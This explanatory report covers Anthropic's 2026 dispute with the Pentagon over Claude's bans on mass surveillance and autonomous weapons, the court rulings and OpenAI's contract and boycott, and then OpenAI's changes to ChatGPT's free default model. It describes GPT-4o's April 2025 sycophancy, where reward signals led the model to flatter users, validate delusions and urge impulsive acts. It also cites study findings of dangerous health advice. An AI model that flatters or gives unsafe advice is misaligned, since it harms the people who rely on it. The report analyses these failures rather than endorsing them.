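US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's version had a looser usage policy than the public one, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With both bans in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

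That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, from December until early March.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. The two threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

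The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

### The government's case and Anthropic's case

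Trump and Hegseth argued that elected officials should decide how American forces fight. Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, the president commands the military, and courts can rule on whether officials have broken the law. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. On this view, an "any lawful use" term still leaves the Pentagon bound by law. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it for every agency and vendor at once, whereas a company's managers can rewrite its usage policy whenever they choose.

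The Pentagon also worried about relying on a vendor during combat. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans, which a commander under attack may not have time to do. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

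Government lawyers added that Anthropic could train its own policy views into a new version of Claude without telling the Pentagon. Tests might miss this, because nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of "mission-critical" AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

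Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic banned the use of Claude to run weapons without a human because its testing suggested that Claude could not do this reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It imposed the surveillance ban because it believed that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, software might combine the purchases, movements and public posts of millions of people into individual profiles without anyone breaking a law.

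Anthropic also denied that it could veto anything during an operation. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it. Once the Pentagon installs a version, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The bans were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. Amodei told officials that he had no objection to the operation the executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

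The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Its worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, but it applies to every AI company, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. The argument from elected authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to stop a military contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

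### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the two sides had negotiated for only a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

OpenAI's published terms allowed any lawful use and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By 2 March Altman had posted amendments, one of which bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls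 Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that Altman called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision."

### What ChatGPT users did

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, and many users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) put participation at over 1.5 million on 1 March, and QuitGPT soon claimed more than 2.5 million. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, QuitGPT's figure covered people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. It therefore doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT, because someone who shared a post and kept using the app would also be counted.

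Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates of app uninstalls and downloads from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covers the reviews and app rankings.

| Measure | Date | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT | 28 February | Up 295% |
| US downloads of ChatGPT | 28 February | Down 13% |
| US downloads of ChatGPT | 1 March | Down a further 5% |
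| US downloads of Claude | 27 February | Up 37% |
| US downloads of Claude | 28 February | Up 51% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store | 28 February | Up 775% |

Claude became the most popular iPhone app on Saturday 28 February and led on all US phone systems by Monday. App store rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, so Claude could pass ChatGPT, which was already on many phones, while still having far fewer users.

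A 295 percent rise means that about four times as many people removed the app as on the previous day. Sensor Tower's typical daily change was 9 percent, so this was a real jump. But the reports give only percentages, not the number of people. If 20,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, for example, 79,000 would have deleted it on Saturday, which is less than 0.01 percent of the 900 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using ChatGPT in a browser.

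The United States and Israel also attacked Iran on Saturday. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* treated the uninstalls as a sign of opposition to the war. Some people with no view on the contract terms may have deleted ChatGPT because the military was about to use it in a war they opposed. Claude's 37 percent rise came on Friday, mostly before OpenAI announced anything. Support for Anthropic, or curiosity about a company that the president had just attacked, explains that rise better than a boycott of OpenAI.

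### Whether the boycott caused the amendment

OpenAI amended its terms within three days of announcing them. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash rather than formal legal review. She cites both the user boycott and an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed.

The boycott cannot have done much financial damage by then. About 5.6 percent of ChatGPT users were paying for it, according to OpenAI's February figures. If the same share of QuitGPT's 2.5 million people had Plus subscriptions and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose 139,000 subscriptions, worth $33 million a year. The true loss could be larger, because people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are probably more likely than average to have one. It could also be much smaller, since many of the 2.5 million may only have shared a post.

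OpenAI had fewer employees than users, but employees were harder to replace, and Anthropic would have been glad to hire some of them. Altman had to answer them in person, and at a staff meeting that week he told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," meaning that the Pentagon would. The boycott hurt OpenAI publicly, as its app's rating fell and a rival reached the top of the App Store. Pressure from employees and from the boycott probably reinforced each other.

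OpenAI would probably not have amended the deal so soon without the backlash. Users and staff acted over the same few days, so the timing can't be used to separate their effects, and no internal account that would do so has come out. OpenAI reversed course in three days, with its own staff among the critics, whereas Zoom took 15 days to reverse its position on encryption, under pressure from petitioners and senators.

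### What the amended wording restricts

Tillipman doubts that the new sentence on surveillance restricts much. It begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon can argue that the sentence bans only what the law already bans, and the Pentagon is the first to interpret the law. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included profiles of 200 Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody had broken the term because the analyst did not set out to monitor Americans. The published language doesn't define domestic surveillance, which leaves room for that argument.

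The requirement that intelligence agencies get a new agreement is clearer, since it is fairly easy to tell whether the NSA is a customer. The amendment did not add a similar ban on autonomous weapons, for which the deal still relied on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said the contract locked in that law and policy "as they exist today", but it did not publish the full text, so outsiders can't check how this works.

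A vendor also has few ways to enforce such terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the agreement must usually keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon often buys AI through more flexible agreements that give the company only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not say which kind of agreement it had signed.

OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than the contract wording. OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud deployment, with filters and monitoring that it calls a safety stack, and says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its limits. *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI after rejecting Anthropic, which had no technical means of blocking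 a request.

Those controls may not last, because Hegseth's memo told officials to prefer models without such constraints. Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

### Whether users stayed away

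ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide despite the boycott. It also reported that visits to Claude's website had grown 43 percent in a month and nearly 300 percent in a year. The yearly figure averages about 12 percent a month, so the latest month was unusually strong, but Claude's traffic had been growing fast long before the dispute.

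ChatGPT's weekly users and paying subscribers both grew over the following months, so the boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's totals. Those totals can't show whether the people who left came back, because new users would offset any who didn't. Nobody has published figures that follow the same users from March onwards or count how many of the new Claude users stayed.

### How much leverage the Pentagon had

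The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Hegseth's designation put far more at risk because it also affected Anthropic's revenue from other companies that did business with the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One partner switched to a competitor's model even for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. Lin's order contains the weaker claim that more than 100 customers made worried inquiries.

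An ordinary buyer can withdraw only its own business. The Pentagon used this leverage first, and it worked fairly well, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The Pentagon's much larger threat failed to remove the last two restrictions. The Pentagon then got its "any lawful use" term from OpenAI.

This is a problem for the idea that strong buyers make AI safer. A hospital that bargains over patient records wants to protect its own patients, but the Pentagon was bargaining for freedom to use the model, and the Americans it might monitor had no part in the negotiations. ChatGPT users pushed for limits, although most of them paid nothing and had no contract to renegotiate. They helped win a few sentences in OpenAI's agreement, but there is no sign that they changed the Pentagon's position on Anthropic. Tillipman concludes that contracts are the wrong place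 to settle such questions because they bind only the parties who sign them. She wants Congress and the courts to decide how the military may use AI.

### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously alter a military system. A federal court in California heard the challenge to its use. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Congress assigned challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

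Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war.

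On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused section 3252. Michael's emails were part of her evidence. On 2 March he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, and on 4 March he wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

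The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, section 3252, so her ruling on that law and the exclusion under the 2018 law both stand.

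Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, which she thought did not include a company openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading could apply to OpenAI too if its filters blocked a lawful military request.

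On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. The court had not yet decided as of 20 November, the date of the latest news on the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

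### Claude's return to federal purchasing

After Trump's order in February, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. The State Department, the Treasury and others also stopped using Claude. Lin's order of 26 March restored the conditions that existed before the ban. Agencies could still drop Claude for lawful reasons, but not because Trump had told them to. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of her order, and it complied for the next five months.

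Some officials also wanted to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports from around that time, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

Will reported that by 17 September GSA was again offering Claude on its website at $1 per user. The best-documented reason is the court order, which removed the legal basis for the government-wide ban. Lin had made the protection permanent in August. A week later, the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which left GSA free to sign its discount deal for civilian agencies in October.

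At the time of that deal, Anthropic said that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations used Claude, and that weekly users of its government version had risen about eightfold since February. Agencies began cutting Claude off on 27 February, so the increase would look larger if Anthropic started counting after that date.

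## ChatGPT's default model for free users, 2025 to 2026

People who disliked OpenAI's Pentagon deal could switch from ChatGPT to Claude, but free users who stayed had much less say over which model answered them, because OpenAI picks a default for everyone and few users change it. In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference." The number of weekly users has since more than doubled. A mistake in the default, or a correction to it, can now reach hundreds of millions of people within a day or two.

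### How OpenAI sets the default

A default model's behaviour depends on how OpenAI trains it, what the company tests before release, what standing instructions the company adds and what rules it uses to choose which model answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. The company starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers written by people or older models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

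The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90 percent of the total and approval for 10 percent, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If quality counts for 60 percent and approval for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

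Before release, OpenAI runs the new model through standard sets of questions and checks its answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also chat with it in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

The model receives standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. OpenAI can rewrite them without retraining the model. In January 2026 it used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant, then the default for free users, more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

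The default model may not answer every message. A free user who reaches a usage limit may get a smaller model for the rest of the day, and for a time ChatGPT also switched models depending on the question.

### GPT-4o's excessive agreement in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, almost a year after the model came to ChatGPT, and everyone had it by the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it agreed with users and praised them too readily. OpenAI wrote that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

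OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem, in which a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of improving its answers.

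Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

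OpenAI monitored the first two days of the update's use and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also admitted it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the change to be subtle.

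This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake. But it is more believable because some of it is unflattering, such as the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts.

The reversal supports the rival claim that mass use exposes faults and leads to fixes for everyone. Free users got the older version back without a contract or a campaign, and Altman posted on 29 April that the rollback was complete for them but not yet for paying users. There is no sign that a business customer forced the change. But the few users in the A/B test had already met the fault and rated it well, so it was not a rare fault that only a huge audience could find. The larger release helped because people could compare their conversations in public, where flattery looked much worse than it had to the person receiving it.

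User ratings also contributed to the problem. Free users have no contract they can use to demand safety, but they can give responses a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had given those ratings more influence over the model. When users reward agreement, they push the default model toward agreeing more, which may harm them.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-4o disappeared from consumer accounts as soon as they received GPT-5, and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in the new model.

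Many users were angry. The Verge reported that people on Reddit compared the change to losing a close friend, while others complained that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less helpful. Some of the complaints had a technical cause. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said the system for switching between GPT-5's models had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber."

Altman agreed on 8 August to let Plus subscribers use GPT-4o again. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August the model was back in the menu for all paid plans, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to lost subscribers, but nobody has published how many people cancelled. Altman explained that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o's traits, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI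 Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's personality "warmer and more familiar" for everyone, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-5 began adding small remarks such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. Altman had wanted the new personality to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

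The difference between the two groups may come down to computing costs. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* complained that a model people had used for free was now behind a $20 paywall. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, denied that cost was the reason for removing GPT-4o and said OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing between models. That doesn't explain why only paying users could get GPT-4o back. OpenAI said it limited another old model, GPT-4.5, to the expensive Pro plan because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models.

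GPT-4o's return is fairly good evidence that users can make a model's behaviour hard to remove. People protested when OpenAI took away the model, which was known for being too agreeable, and the company restored it within days. However, the restored version was not the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Unlike free users, subscribers could also stop paying.

### Notice and choice on each plan

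On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave subscribers 15 days' notice, which was hardly "plenty". They protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI removed GPT-4o anyway.

OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users could not choose it, so this figure understates its popularity among those who could. But if everyone who chose it was among the 5.6 percent of users who had a consumer subscription in February, they were still only roughly 1.8 percent of subscribers (0.1 ÷ 5.6).

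OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave Business, Enterprise and Edu (education) customers until 3 April, seven weeks after other subscribers lost the model, to keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a particular job). Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products could keep using it after that. Turley had told The Verge in August that OpenAI would warn people before retiring GPT-4o "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans", so the company already gave notice to business customers when it gave consumers none.

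In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for all users. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported that paid users could keep the older model for three months, while free users had to switch immediately.

| Change | Free | Plus and Pro | Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | No notice; GPT-4o did not return | No notice; GPT-4o back within days | GPT-4o restored on all paid plans; Enterprise got GPT-5 later than consumers |
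| GPT-4o retires, February 2026 | Already gone | 15 days' notice | Kept in custom GPTs until 3 April |
| GPT-5.5 Instant replaces GPT-5.3 Instant, May 2026 | Immediate switch | Old model available for three months | Old model available for three months |
| Choice in the chat menu, late October 2026 | A cheaper model, with a button for harder questions | Several models and levels of reasoning | Several models, subject to the administrator's settings |

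Users on paid plans may not notice a coming change either. When GPT-5.2 left ChatGPT in June 2026, a user posted *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice* on OpenAI's user forum, complaining of seeing no warning in the app. OpenAI had announced the retirement three months earlier, but the user had found a date of 10 August in a list for developers.

Notice of a model change is most useful to an organisation that tests what it uses. A hospital that tried out a chatbot on old cases before buying it could repeat the test on the new model and delay the switch if errors had increased. Free users have no period in which they can keep using an older model, but OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that administrators can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

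However, the right to keep an old model doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. According to OpenAI's figures in Axios, GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5 percent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law. By that measure, subscribers who stayed with GPT-5.3 Instant in May chose the less accurate model, while free users were given the more accurate one without a choice.

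### The router and its removal for free users

OpenAI also meant GPT-5 to solve the problem that most people don't know which model suits their question. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explained that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a group of models. Some were fast and cheap, and others were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and can take minutes. Both kinds also had smaller "mini" versions.

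A router examined each question and picked a model. It might send a request for the capital of Peru to the fast model and a question about drug interactions to a reasoning model. If it picked the wrong model, the user could get a poor answer without knowing that a better model was available.

The router led far more people to use reasoning models than the menu had. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* quotes figures that Altman gave soon after launch. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Subscribers could already pick a reasoning model before August, but most had not.

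On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for the Free and Go plans, so these users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. The change gave them no new option, although OpenAI said it was meant "to maximize choice". If they returned to their pre-router habits, fewer than one in a hundred would use the reasoning model.

OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source told the magazine that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people didn't like waiting. The Decoder, which summarised the WIRED report, also cited the cost of the reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that the company was counting on free users not to check which model they had.

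The cost could have been considerable, because even a small share of expensive answers can raise the average noticeably. Suppose that a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, a made-up figure used only for illustration. If 1 percent of answers use reasoning, the average answer costs 1.09 times as much as a fast one. At 7 percent, it costs 1.63 times as much, an increase of about half. This calculation treats Altman's percentages as shares of answers, though they may refer to people. OpenAI had no advertising income from free users to offset the cost, since it did not begin testing ads until February 2026.

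### What happened to conversations about distress

In September 2025 OpenAI was also using the router for safety, sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better. The Decoder and Gizmodo reported that free users lost this protection in December. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests.

Free users seem to have lost less when the router was removed than these reports suggest, because ChatGPT had stopped sending conversations with users in distress to the slower reasoning model about two months earlier. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with help from mental health experts and said it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model. ChatGPT then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant for a faster reply.

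It is still hard to know whether free users were as safe in December as in September, because OpenAI set the tests, ran them and decided that the result was good enough. OpenAI saves money by using the faster model, so it has a reason to accept that result, although the model may well have improved as much as OpenAI said.

OpenAI also ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes." Its December notice to Free and Go users didn't say this. The omission doesn't prove that free users lack the protection, and OpenAI could easily clarify whether they have it.

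### The free default in late 2026

Until the summer of 2026, free users generally started with the same fast model as subscribers and moved to a mini model when they reached a limit. In August, OpenAI lifted the cap on free text chats and gave free users a separate default, GPT-5.6 Luna. Plus and Pro users got a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which version of Luna free users have now. According to the release notes, the Free and Go plans would start moving to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from late October, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. On both pages, Free and Go get Luna while the more expensive plans get Sol. OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The "Think" button for harder questions gives Luna more time instead of switching to Sol.

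Go subscribers also appear to have lost some choice. In its mid-2026 guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed Go among the plans that let users pick a model. By October, Go subscribers had the same models as free users.

### User habits and OpenAI's costs

Users and costs have both shaped the free default, but at different times. Users' habits have most clearly affected the chatbot's personality. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer eight days after its launch, and said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Free users received those models too, so the complaints that got subscribers GPT-4o back also changed the default for people who had never complained. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept growing, which suggests that most users will accept a change even when a minority strongly objects.

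It is harder to tell why OpenAI removed the router, because slow answers both annoy users and cost OpenAI money. Plus and Pro users kept automatic switching for another nine months, even though they had to wait just as long for a reasoning model, so impatience alone doesn't explain why free users lost it first. Subscribers may ask harder questions and be more willing to wait, as their greater use of reasoning suggests, but they also pay for the computing power. If speed had been the only problem, OpenAI could have kept the router and let users cut the model's reasoning short with the "Answer now" button.

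OpenAI probably moved free users to Luna mainly to cut costs. There were no public protests for a cheaper model, and OpenAI continued to offer Sol to people on higher plans. In return, free users got unlimited chats, which many of them may value more than a few messages with a stronger model. Whether the move also made them less safe depends on how much worse the cheaper models are at answering important questions. Health advice is one of the few subjects with any evidence on this.

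### A study of health conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used real conversations, whereas most tests of chatbots' medical advice use questions that researchers or doctors have invented. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants exported their entire ChatGPT histories, and a program removed names and other personal details before upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health.

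Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each of ChatGPT's replies on how likely harm was, how serious it could be and whether the reply included suitable warnings. It then gave each reply an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted scores from 1 to 3 as high-risk.

About one in five conversations was high-risk, with rates from 20.6 percent in Nigeria to 26.3 percent in Pakistan. The rate was 8 to 12 percent for general health information but 40 to 48 percent for questions about managing a particular condition. In one case, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease.

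Some advice was dangerous only because of the user's personal circumstances. ChatGPT suggested heavy weight training to a user in India, which the judge rated low-risk until it was given earlier conversations showing that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. When the researchers rescored 5,657 conversations with such histories included, the high-risk share rose from 29.3 to 44.9 percent. In many of the high-risk cases they examined, the user had already given ChatGPT the information it needed.

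### The higher risk rate for GPT-5-mini

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared models, using the 14,420 health conversations in which a single model gave every answer. GPT-5-mini had the highest high-risk rate in each of the four countries, ranging from 30.1 to 40.6 percent, compared with 19.0 to 24.3 percent for the full GPT-5.

Free users did receive mini models during this period. From May 2025, those who reached their GPT-4o limit got GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 launched with a mini version in August 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5 Instant Mini remained the fallback for people over their limits until April 2026, which is after the study's data end.

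But paying users could also reach a mini model. ChatGPT switched Plus subscribers to GPT-5 Thinking mini after 3,000 reasoning messages in a week, and they could also select it from a menu. Also, 44.5 percent of the study's participants were Indian, and between November 2025 and January 2026 OpenAI offered people in India a free year of Go, which had higher limits than the free tier. Because the researchers compared models, not subscription plans, the mini model's result is only a rough guide to what free users received.

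The two models may also receive different kinds of conversations, because no one assigned conversations to models at random. Users start a conversation on the fallback model only after using up their allowance for the better one. Some may have used it up because they are worried and have been asking questions all day, and they may ask about more serious problems.

People who end up on the mini model may also have longer conversations, which could raise the high-risk rate because each conversation's worst reply determines its score. If every reply had a 3 percent chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five replies would have a 14 percent chance of counting as high-risk, and one with 15 replies would have a 37 percent chance. The mini model could then look more dangerous only because people talked to it for longer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that people who end up on a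 mini model are self-selected, and they do not claim that any particular release is unsafe by design.

The scores are also uncertain. No doctor checked them, although one of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. That suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many dangerous replies the judge missed. The researchers also don't know whether anybody was harmed. The participants were willing to share private conversations for money, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men, so the figures don't represent all ChatGPT users in these countries.

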